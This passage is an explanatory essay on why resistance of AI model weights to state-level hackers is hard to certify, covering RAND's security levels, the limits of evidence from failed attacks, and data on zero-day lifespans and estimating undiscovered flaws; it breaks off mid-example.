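# Why resistance to the most capable attackers is so hard to certify

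## What a certificate of resistance would have to say

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model can do useful work. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights has the model, so the companies that build the most capable models keep them secret. Under some company policies and proposed standards, that secrecy should hold even against the best hackers of the most powerful states. A certificate would be a qualified assessor's statement, which others could rely on, that a particular company's protection meets this requirement. Auditors routinely issue such statements about ordinary computer security. It is an open question whether anyone could honestly issue one about state hackers, and much of the difficulty appears as soon as one tries to write the certificate.

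The reason for guarding the weights above everything else is economic. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, points out that they concentrate all the expensive parts of building a model: the data, the research and the computing, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only to pay for running the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and to know its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. The thief can also use the model without the maker's filters and monitoring, which is the reason Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives for its own precautions in *Activating ASL3 Protections*. A leak also can't be reversed, and by 2024 RAND already counted one, arguably two, involving a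 model that was among the most capable of its time.

### RAND's two scales

RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each class of attacker has all the abilities of the classes below it. The levels have since become a common standard of comparison. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 policy refers to SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry.

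| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Strength of the claim | Some of the measures listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | "can likely thwart" | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | "can likely thwart most" | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
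| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders such as disgruntled employees | "can likely thwart" | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies | "can likely thwart most" | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
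| SL5 | OC5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

An OC5 operation is what "top-tier attacker" means from here on.

RAND defines each level by an outcome, that certain attackers fail, and illustrates it with a list of measures. It relied on expert judgement to link the measures to the outcome. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, collected 38 ways of stealing weights, and had the experts estimate how feasible each was for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5. It then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the relevant attack. Further rounds of consultation adjusted the lists, for instance by adding overlapping layers in case one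 fails. The procedure did not include building a system with the listed measures and having attackers test it. This would have been impossible for SL5, which RAND judged in 2024 to be not yet achievable because some of the measures still had to be developed.

The experts also disagreed most about the highest security levels, where a certificate would matter most. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 list would already hold off every attacker in the world, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. A compromise between those positions may well be sensible planning advice, but it's a weak basis for telling a government that the weights are safe. RAND doesn't offer it for that purpose and calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A later SL5 standard is meant to narrow that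 gap.

### SL5 as a testable statement

RAND words SL5 in two ways that are not equivalent. Its overview describes a system "protected from" top-priority operations, with no exceptions. The formal definition asks only for a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. Taken literally, a system satisfies the formal definition if somebody can make a plausible case for it, even if the case turns out to be wrong. An assessor could certify that much after reading a good argument. But a regulator who has to decide whether a company may build a dangerous model wants to know about the weights, and for that the certificate needs a form something like this:

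*The probability that attackers of class A, spending effort E, fail to obtain the weights of system S during period T is at least p.*

RAND's vocabulary specifies the attacker and the effort well. The OC5 definition describes the equivalent of up to about 1,000 specialists, with skills years ahead of anything public, who work for years on a single operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Beyond that budget, they also have the infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades.

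The definition doesn't specify how long the system has to hold out, and the "years" in it are years of work by the attacker. It doesn't specify a probability either, since "most" could mean 51 percent or 99. And "most" refers to operations, whereas a company loses its weights if a single operation succeeds. Suppose five independent attempts each have a 90 percent chance of failing, which surely qualifies as "most". The chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, because states learn from their failures, so the figure only illustrates how much lower the chance of keeping the weights can be than the chance of thwarting one operation. The same gap exists one level down, at OC4, and may be wider there in practice, because that class includes states that can mount more than 100 such operations a year and could direct several at one company. RAND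 similarly warns that its feasibility scores describe single operations and understate the danger from many.

A certificate would also have to define the system it covers. RAND considered five settings where weights need protection: training, research, the company's own use, the public service through which customers query the model, and installations that another organisation runs. A certificate for the storage vault alone would be much easier to write than one for all five, but less useful, because a thief can choose which setting to attack.

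One participant in an online discussion of AI security took SL5 to mean that a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. This reading includes most of what a certificate would need to specify. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of theft is 5 to 11 percent each year, and the chance that the weights are still safe after five years is between 57 and 77 percent. Two assessors who both wrote "SL5" would therefore be making quite different promises if one had two years in mind and the other had five.

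Another participant, who had worked in formal security evaluation, replied that state-proof security does not exist. The two disagreed partly about the attacker. The sceptic had taken "top priority" to mean the priorities of the entire Chinese state, on a level with the survival of the regime, and held that no measures could give even 80 percent protection against that for two years. The first writer had meant the three most important hacking operations of the year, and quoted the OC5 definition to show it. The sceptic accepted that this was a somewhat weaker opponent but still thought it unreasonable to expect a file in daily use to survive two years against it. Neither had data, so the exchange can't settle who was right, but it suggests that much of a disagreement about SL5 can come from a term that the label leaves undefined. The sceptic had also needed to ask which SL5 was meant, because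 ISA/IEC 62443, an older family of standards for industrial control systems, has its own SL levels.

### Controls, their working, and the attacker's failure

The same sceptic complained that documents about security levels tend to equate security with enforcing a policy, when even perfect enforcement wouldn't make it the right policy. This distinction is useful because the word "certified" obscures it.

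One of Anthropic's controls is a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights. An assessor can attest that the control exists after looking at the configuration and the written procedure. With more work, the assessor can attest that it functions as designed by logging in as a single engineer, requesting the weights, and confirming that the system refuses, then repeating the test with an administrator's account and during an emergency override. But a certificate of resistance would have to attest that attackers fail, and no amount of testing this rule can establish that. A thief might bribe both approvers, exploit a flaw in the approval software, or find a copy of the weights that the rule doesn't cover. RAND gives such a copy as an example of how otherwise comprehensive security can fail, and adds that heavy spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap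 in another.

An assessor can finish checking whether controls exist and function, because the controls can be listed. Evidence about whether attacks succeed, known as outcome-based assurance, has to cover routes that nobody listed. This helps explain why most of what companies publish, and most of what outsiders check, is evidence of the first, easier kind. Anthropic, for example, describes its weight protection as more than 100 security controls, which is a claim that the controls exist. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US government catalogue, and an auditor can check those one at a time. The SL4 benchmark comes closer to testing outcomes, because it requires the company's own testers to try to get the weights out, by hand and with automated tools. It is unclear how much their failure would show about a state's chances.

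Some public assessments don't even check whether controls exist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, including security measures. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that companies may not do what their documents promise.

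### The dispute of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest retelling. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

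The grade became less precise as others reported it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) kept the phrase "at or just below". The summary above Mehta's (2026) article, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both companies below a "required" Level 3. But RAND's report doesn't require anyone to reach a particular level, and it leaves open which outcome a given model calls for.

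Anthropic's objection seems inconsistent with the risk report it had published four months earlier, in August 2026. According to a blog commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report's appendix on weight security limits the company's protections to cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. The appendix excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together novel zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker and to defenders. Anthropic adds that no developer of frontier models, itself included, meets that higher bar. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reads the same passage more broadly, as excluding state actors in general. The difference matters for a certificate because, on the narrower reading, Anthropic still means to stop a state team that relies on known flaws and stolen passwords.

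The protections in question belong to ASL-3, Anthropic's own standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. That same month it amended a footnote in its policy, according to the change log in Anthropic (2026). The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers, and the amendment widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop "insider threats", and its definition mentions no exception for sophisticated insiders. A strict reviewer could therefore place Anthropic just short of SL3 from its published documents alone. It is not known whether RAND's reviewers reasoned this way.

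None of the parties produced evidence about whether a state attack would succeed. The newspaper cited two unnamed people who described reviews that it attributed to others. If Anthropic is right, the reviewers judged from outside. Rosen had studied the companies' practices, though it's unclear from the press accounts how closely. Anthropic had the access that everyone else lacked, but it published only a statement of scope and a list of ten controls, with caveats on six of them blacked out, as ai.rud.is notes. The scope statement is probably the best evidence, since a company has little reason to invent a weakness of this kind. But it records what Anthropic designed its defences to resist, not whether a state would get through or how much effort that would take.

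The lack of access would have invalidated an SL5 rating for the two companies, but it matters less because RAND rated them low. An assessor can refuse a certificate after finding just one missing security measure, or one kind of attacker that the company itself declines to defend against, and even an outsider can find either. To grant the certificate, the assessor would have to rule out every route to the weights, and full access to the company's systems would not be enough for that.

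## Why surviving attacks does not prove security

An assessor can learn much more from a successful attack than from a failed one. If the assessor can't list every route to the weights, the company could instead let skilled people attack the system, count how often they reach the weights, and ask for a certificate if they never do. This would at least measure what a regulator cares about. A theft would prove that the system was insecure, but if every attack failed, the system might be secure or the attackers might have been unlucky, short of time or busy with the wrong route.

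### Herley's argument

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research divides the possible ways of protecting something into those that will avoid bad outcomes and those that won't. He doesn't define a bad outcome, and assumes only that people recognise one when it happens. Watching a system fail shows that it belongs to the second group, but no observation can show that it belongs to the first, because it may still fail later. Herley mentions that he had used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't show that the password is safe, or refute someone who insists that a thief will eventually guess it.

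Herley calls any claim that a security measure is necessary unfalsifiable, because no possible observation could count against it. This is true whether or not the measure is sensible. For example, refuting the claim that weights are secure only on a completely isolated network would require showing that a system outside such a network is secure, and nobody can observe that. Ten years without a theft from a connected server would not be enough, since a thief may succeed in the eleventh.

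Observations can refute a claim that certain measures are sufficient, but never confirm it, whereas they cannot even refute a claim that the measures are necessary. If a company says that any system with all of RAND's SL5 measures will prevent theft of its weights, a single theft from such a system would refute the claim, but no number of years without one would confirm it. Herley warns that people easily go from claiming sufficiency to claiming necessity, because the same evidence seems to support both, and that no later observation will expose the mistake.

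A certificate of resistance is a claim that the existing defences are enough. A successful attack would refute that claim, and being refutable counts in its favour. Herley's argument is a stronger objection to the list of measures behind the certificate. A newly discovered attack can justify adding a measure to a standard, but no observation can justify removing one. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) describes how, inside organisations, managers readily believe that an extra control helps, and nobody can refute the objection that removing one would hurt. Lists of controls therefore tend to grow whether or not the controls work, and a longer list in a later standard is weak evidence that attackers will fail.

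The distinction also suggests that one side of the disagreement among RAND's experts is much easier to refute than the other. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker in the world, which a single theft by a state from an SL3 company would disprove. Others thought no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. To refute them, someone would have to see such operations fail and know that they were full-scale attempts, which outsiders can rarely know. The pessimists may well be right, but nearly all the evidence that could ever become public would favour them, so the lack of public evidence for the optimists' view is only weak evidence against it.

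Herley considers several ways around the problem. One is to define security as meeting a list of goals, which an auditor can check. But a thief may succeed by a method the goals don't mention. If a company then adds a goal to cover that method, it concedes that its real aim was to keep thieves out. Another way is to claim only that a measure improves security. Herley points out that passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have identical voyages unless a ship sinks, so the lack of a visible difference doesn't show that lifeboats are useless. But if the lack of a difference never counts against a measure, no observation can count against it.

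Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which the measure should make a difference. "A sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague a condition, because after any disappointing result somebody can reply that the attackers weren't motivated enough. RAND's OC5 is much better because it gives figures for staff, time and money. A deadline also helps, since Herley's proof applies only to predictions without one. A claim that the weights will stay safe for two years can be checked after two years, provided that the company would notice a theft, but by then the certificate has expired. Testing a claim about the *probability* of safety takes more than one such result.

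Kang and Kim (2026) make a related argument from mathematical logic in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. They treat "this program is unsafe" as the claim that some input makes the program misbehave within some number of steps. One working exploit proves this claim, and anyone can check the exploit by running it. "This program is safe" is a claim about every input and every number of steps, which no finite list of passed tests covers. Logicians call the first kind of claim Σ₁ and the second Π₁. Kang and Kim prove that a cleverer attacker, such as an AI model trained on every known exploit, would not remove this limit on testing. Any automatic search that gives up after a budget fixed in advance will report "no exploit found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good its guesses are. Real computers have finite memory, so someone could in principle check every state, but a machine with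 *n* bits has up to 2ⁿ states, and *n* runs into the billions.

The theorem is about procedures that must work for all programs. It doesn't rule out a proof that one particular program is safe, and engineers have written such proofs for some software. Under the theorem, assurance is also all or nothing, so fourteen thousand failed attacks are as worthless as fourteen. A regulator who would accept a probability needs a finer measure.

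### Trust without proof

Surviving tests does not prove a theory in physics either. Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, use the old example of the swans, in which the next one may be black however many white ones people have seen. The same is true of every general claim about the world, including Newton's laws, which engineers still rely on. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, most working scientists ask that a theory make predictions that could turn out wrong, try hard to refute them, and rely on the theories that survive. Pavlovic (2015), in *Towards a Science of Trust*, applies this to security by rewriting a passage from the physicist Richard Feynman. A system that passes all its tests is "simply not proved insecure", and a wider range of attacks may break it later. He concludes that every security claim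 has a lifetime.

Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives nine reasons why security guarantees fail, including properties that nobody thought to require, assumptions that an attacker can violate, and reliance on flawed tools. Since none of the nine will go away, he proposes that defenders keep looking for counterexamples. They protect a system, find a way to break it anyway, work out why their technique missed the flaw, repair both the system and the technique, and start again. On this view, trust in a defence rests on the attacks it has already been repaired to withstand.

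This reply seems right. Regulators don't demand certainty from drug makers, and it would be strange to demand it from AI companies. Herley's argument therefore doesn't rule out a certificate that claims only limited confidence. But the reply makes the certificate depend on a record of *severe* tests, meaning attacks that would probably have succeeded if the system had been weak. Ordinary use is not a severe test. Böhme recalls a hacking contest in 2024 at which one person, Manfred Paul, broke Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, although 3.5 billion people use Chrome alone and Google has a renowned team looking for its flaws. He argues that a system nobody has a reason to attack may look secure only until somebody has one. By the same logic, a company's success in keeping a weak model's weights safe for years is little evidence that it could protect a model that a foreign government badly wants.

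The tested claim must also be specific enough to be proved false. Herley and van Oorschot use the saying that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge, which no counterexample can refute because the speaker decides who counts as a true Scotsman. A company could defend a certificate for OC5 in the same way. If a state stole the weights, the company could say that the operation must have exceeded the effort named in the certificate, and few people outside that state could contradict the company.

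### How many failures would be enough

Suppose, generously, that a record of severe tests exists. Let *q* be the unknown chance that one full-scale operation succeeds, and suppose the operations are independent and all have the same *q*. The chance that *n* of them fail in a row is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ. An assessor who wants 95 percent confidence rejects any value of *q* that would make the observed run of failures less than 5 percent likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

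(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the solution is close to *q* = 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failures in a row, no successes | Highest success rate still compatible at 95 percent confidence | The shortcut 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no limit |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 14 | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

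With a 5 percent cutoff for chance, showing that attacks succeed less than 20 percent of the time takes 14 straight failures, because 0.8¹³ is 5.5 percent and 0.8¹⁴ is 4.4 percent. Showing a rate below 10 percent takes 29. These two rates match the reading of SL5 as an 80 to 90 percent chance of holding out. One failed operation, however impressive, rules out only success rates above 95 percent.

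An assessor who already has an opinion about *q* can use Bayesian statistics to combine it with the record. If the assessor considers every value of *q* equally plausible beforehand, the requirement falls only from 14 and 29 failures to 13 and 28. An assessor who was already confident in the design would need far fewer. But then most of the confidence in the certificate would come from the assessor's opinion of the design, on which RAND's experts held opposite views.

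At OC5's upper limit of $1 billion per operation, fourteen failed attacks would cost $14 billion and twenty-nine would cost $29 billion, and each might take years. A friendly government could run one or two against its own country's companies, but is unlikely to run fourteen against a single system. Hired testers cost less, but they aren't an OC5 operation, and how well their failures predict that an OC5 operation would also fail is a separate question.

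The remaining evidence is real attacks, but the company can't count *n* for these, because states don't announce failed operations and the company may see only a strange login or nothing at all. It also can't count the successes reliably, because a theft that nobody noticed looks like a year without an attack. Pooling the experience of several companies would give more attacks to count, but the companies run different systems, and the formula needs repeated trials of the same one. Common attacks pose a milder version of this problem. Herley calculates that if one user in a million falls victim to a certain attack each year, researchers would need to observe millions of users for several years to see whether a countermeasure helps, and OC5 attackers have perhaps a few dozen potential victims in the world.

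### Attackers are not random wear

Even twenty-nine failures would be misleading, because the formula assumes independent trials with a constant *q*. Those assumptions are reasonable for an aircraft part. To learn how long a wing bracket lasts, an engineer can take brackets from the production line and load them until they crack, using loads that match those in flight. Cracking depends on the metal and the load, so the next bracket from the same line will behave much like the ones tested, and each trial is close to an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Unlike a system under attack, the bracket faces no opponent who has read the test report and looks for a load the engineer left out.

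Attackers on one target, by contrast, have a lot in common. Several states may buy the same tools, recruit from the same schools and read the same public research. Suppose the fourteen operations came from four states, each of which tried much the same method several times. The record would amount to roughly four independent trials, and the upper bound on the success rate would rise from 19 to 53 percent.

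Attackers also learn. When an operation fails because a rule requires two approvals, the next team knows to look for a way around the rule, so the fifteenth attempt is not a repeat of the first. Defenders learn too, and each repair they make produces a system that the earlier trials did not test. It is hard to say in general which side gains more. An assessor could perhaps argue that the repairs outpaced the attackers, but that argument would rest on engineering judgement, not on the formula.

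The attacker's choice of route matters most. Suppose a company has ten routes to its model weights, and an attacker has a 40 percent chance of success on each. The company follows a published standard and hardens nine of them until each works only 2 percent of the time. The standard doesn't mention the tenth, so an attacker who chooses that route still has a 40 percent chance.

| How the attacker behaves | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
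|---|---|---|
| Picks one route at random | 40% | 5.8% |
| Scouts first, and finds the weak route nine times in ten | 40% | 36% |
| Has time to try all ten routes, independently | 99% | 50% |

The programme appears very effective against an attacker who picks routes at random, but it barely changes the success rate of one who scouts. The published standard may even make scouting easier, since anyone can read which routes it covers. If the company now runs its fourteen test attacks, the probability that all of them fail is 43 percent when the testers choose routes at random and 75 percent when they keep to the nine routes in the standard. If all fourteen do fail, the company will have statistical evidence of a success rate below 20 percent, even though a scouting thief would succeed 36 percent of the time.

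The example is a caricature, and its last row shows one way it is unfair to defenders. If attackers can try everything, closing nine routes halves their chance of success. Herley makes the broader point that switching routes usually takes new skills, new tools and time. He thinks probabilities can be very useful in practice, given realistic limits on attackers' knowledge and budgets. He is surely right about ordinary crime. Böhme, too, describes attackers as trying the easiest attack first and moving on to the next when a defence blocks it, and a criminal with other possible victims may move on to one of them. An OC5 operation has one particular target, and the difficulty of switching routes limits it less than any other class of attacker, so the statistical method is weakest for the class that the certificate is about.

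Most tests examine a system during normal operation, but an attacker with years to spend can wait until the company is moving data centres, recovering from an outage or replacing its encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they would move their own systems to new cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of over several years. The change is probably wise, but people often make mistakes during a hurried migration, and tests from 2026 would not cover that period.

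### Cryptography, the best case

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, is the strongest case for trusting a system because attacks on it have failed. Designers publish a cipher in full, so anyone can attack it. Researchers build careers on breaking ciphers, and others can check a claimed break. All the attacks test the same target, because the mathematics is identical for every user. Yet Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence should rest on the ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny and to evolve, not on the absence of attacks. Shafi Goldwasser won a Turing Award for foundational work in cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

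In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third round of a selection by NIST, the US standards agency, before a model, Claude Mythos Preview, helped find the weakness that the experts had missed. No production system depended on HAWK, so in one sense the selection process worked as it should. But the earlier rounds had tested HAWK only against human reviewers, and their results were out of date after a single project with a new kind of attacker.

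In November one of Anthropic's models produced results about lattices, the mathematical objects behind NIST's main standards for quantum-resistant encryption. Two of these standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularities that make encryption faster than with unstructured ones. According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, the most practical attacks had essentially ignored this structure and treated both sorts of lattice as equally hard, but the new quantum algorithm exploits it.

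Anthropic gave the results to several outside cryptographers two weeks before publication. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, stand for now. The new algorithm is faster than older attacks only when a size in the lattice called the degree, *n*, becomes very large. Its running time then grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more components of that size. Even against their smallest versions, the new attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than known attacks that were already out of reach. The group also said that improvements were likely soon, and that nobody yet knew whether they would make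 the standards easier to break. Three days later, NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in the standards.

Anthropic said that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Some of its other results strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. The group took this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure against quantum computers. That seems reasonable, because the same research effort had just made new progress against a closely related target and could plausibly have found an easy flaw if there had been one. A failed attack by somebody who has never broken anything similar would mean much less. The group also urged AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each. Without those details, readers cannot judge how much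 a failed attack shows about a system's security.

The group compared the resources the known attacks require and said what might change, but it did not certify the standards as secure. It advised choosing the highest security level that an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems so that users can replace a scheme quickly. These steps would limit the damage if its assessment turned out to be wrong.

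Cryptography has the best public record of failed attacks of any branch of security, but even that record covers only attackers who publish, and this gap is the one that matters most for OC5. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed that, separately from the lattice results, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected systems, and said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public but "have always existed". The flaws were therefore there to find during all the years in which nobody publicly broke those systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, had found them first. He points out that only people with access to classified information can say, and that the public knows almost nothing about what the agency's many mathematicians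 have achieved since the Second World War. A state that breaks a cipher has good reason to keep that secret.

A company that guards model weights can't build up even the record of survived attacks that a cipher can. Its defences are private and partly secret, differ from every other company's, and change whenever an engineer updates a server. Outsiders who attack them without permission commit a crime, and those who have permission rarely publish. When a cipher weakens, its users can also switch to another to protect whatever they encrypt afterwards, but a company can't take back stolen weights.

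## Flaws that nobody has found yet

The machines that hold model weights depend on software that other people wrote, including operating systems, the software in network equipment, and the programs that divide one computer into several virtual ones. All of this software contains bugs. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, cite estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, and a tenth to a hundredth as many after thorough review. Even at the lowest rate, 0.03 bugs per thousand lines, a system of 50 million lines would contain 1,500 bugs. A thief could not use most of them but would need only a few.

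A tester can quickly check a system against public catalogues of known flaws, but no catalogue lists a zero-day, so the tester would have to discover it. Even after finding ten, the tester would not know whether an eleventh remained. This is one reason to give testers a pretend zero-day instead of asking them to find a real one. Some flaws are also hard to recognise before somebody exploits them. Böhme gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core of 8,700 lines for which researchers wrote a 200,000-line proof that it keeps information confidential. A few years later, the Spectre attack showed that an attacker could infer secrets from small differences in processor timing, which the proof had not covered.

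### A private stock of exploits

An exploit is code that uses a flaw to gain access to a system. Exploits for known flaws fail against a company that installs every update promptly, so a state that wants to break into such companies has a reason to keep zero-day exploits ready. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four zero-days in Microsoft's software. The state could instead protect its own citizens by reporting the flaws it knows about to the software makers. But it could then no longer use those flaws, and rivals that know of different ones would lose nothing. The case for stockpiling therefore depends heavily on how long flaws stay secret and how often other people find the same ones.

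Ablon and Bogart, two RAND researchers, could measure both because an anonymous group of exploit developers gave them its records. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, but the group withheld another 20 to 30 as too sensitive. Ablon and Bogart counted an underlying flaw as public if anyone had mentioned it, even without realising that it was a security problem. More than half were still secret in March 2016. They estimated the flaws' lifetimes using survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. This method counts a flaw that was still secret in March 2016 as having lasted at least until then.

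The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the group found the underlying flaw, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. None of the characteristics tested, such as the type of flaw or whether the source code was public, reliably predicted how long an exploit would last, although the sample may have been too small to reveal a link. Once the group had a usable flaw, it took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit.

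Outsiders also found 0.87 percent of the flaws over 90 days, 5.76 percent over a year, and 40 percent over the whole fourteen years. The yearly figure and the 6.9-year average life, which people often quote together, come from different calculations and don't match. If outsiders found a constant 5.76 percent a year, the average life would be about 17 years. The yearly figure is a median over many one-year windows that differed greatly, so it is a poor guide to the years in which a stockpile loses many flaws at once.

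The difference hardly matters for a certificate. Suppose a state holds ten zero-days in a company's software on the day an assessor certifies the company for two years. On either figure, the state would still have seven to nine of them when the certificate expired. The records also contained five exploits for the software that isolates virtual machines from one another. By 2016 only two of the flaws behind them were public, and the group itself had deliberately revealed one of the two. Ablon and Bogart concluded that only physical separation counts as isolation, which supports RAND's later choice of a completely isolated network for SL5.

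These figures describe one group's collection, and Ablon and Bogart warn against applying them to collections of a different kind. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study counted how often secret flaws became public, whereas critics of stockpiling worry about how often a rival agency finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. Nobody has published that second rate. It could be higher than the one the study measured, since rival agencies may hunt for similar flaws with similar methods, or lower, since an agency that already has a few exploits for a program has little reason to look for more.

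### What researchers have measured since

The study is almost ten years old, and its data are older. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research published in November, still cites the study's figure of 5.7 percent as the estimate of how often others find a privately held flaw. The survey also reports that zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before the flaw became public.

A later RAND study reports much shorter lifespans, but its methods mean it can't show that zero-days now die sooner. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, covers 233 flaws with data up to August 2022, most of which attackers had used. The median lifespan was 82 days for desktop operating systems and 510 days for business network and email equipment. The researchers usually couldn't find out when a flaw had first appeared,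 so they measured from the last major software update before its discovery until the maker released a patch. A flaw that had survived five updates would therefore count as new at the fifth. Their sample also contains only flaws that somebody eventually found, whereas survival analysis also uses those that stayed secret. The figures do suggest that the equipment around a data centre may be a better place to keep an exploit than an employee's laptop, although the 510-day median is based on only ten flaws.

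The best sign of a real change comes from the volunteers who maintain free software. In April, Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for Linux, the operating system on most servers. Tarreau said that reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, that most were now correct, and that two people now reported the same flaw every day, which had never happened before. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, wrote in May that people reported perhaps a third of its valid security flaws more than once.

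A third is far above 0.87 percent in 90 days, but the two figures describe different flaws. Tarreau and Bagnall saw flaws that people chose to report, many of them found with AI models. A state's stock consists of flaws that everyone else has missed, and people who all search in the same way may find very few of them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed the duplicates on "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

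### Estimating how many remain

An assessor doesn't need a list of the remaining flaws if a reliable estimate shows there are almost none. Engineers have borrowed or invented several ways to estimate how many remain.

Reliability-growth curves extrapolate from the pace of discovery. The simplest version assumes that a program starts with *N* flaws and that testers find each of them at the same constant rate *b*. The expected number found by time *t* is then

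*N*(1 − e^(−*bt*)).

The curve of total flaws found rises steeply, then flattens as the flaws run out. If a team finds 60 flaws in the first month, 30 in the second and 15 in the third, and the monthly number keeps halving, the total will approach 120, which leaves 15 to find. But discovery also slows when testers get bored or have exhausted their method. The curve therefore estimates only how many flaws this team would eventually find by working in this way, and a better tool can start a new curve. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in version 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model, an increase that a curve fitted to the earlier results could not have predicted.

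Capture-recapture comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back, and sees how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With software, two teams search the same program separately and compare their lists. Suppose team A finds 60 flaws, team B finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. Team B found half of A's flaws. If B was no more likely to find those than any others, it also found about half of all the flaws there are, which makes the total

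(60 × 50) / 30 = 100.

The two teams found 80 different flaws between them, so about 20 remain. An assessor could report that estimate with a margin of error.

The trouble is that a flaw that is hard for one team to find tends to be hard for the other too. Suppose the program really contains the 100 flaws above and another 400 that are much better hidden, so that each team has only a 2 percent chance of finding any one of them. On average the teams would get these results:

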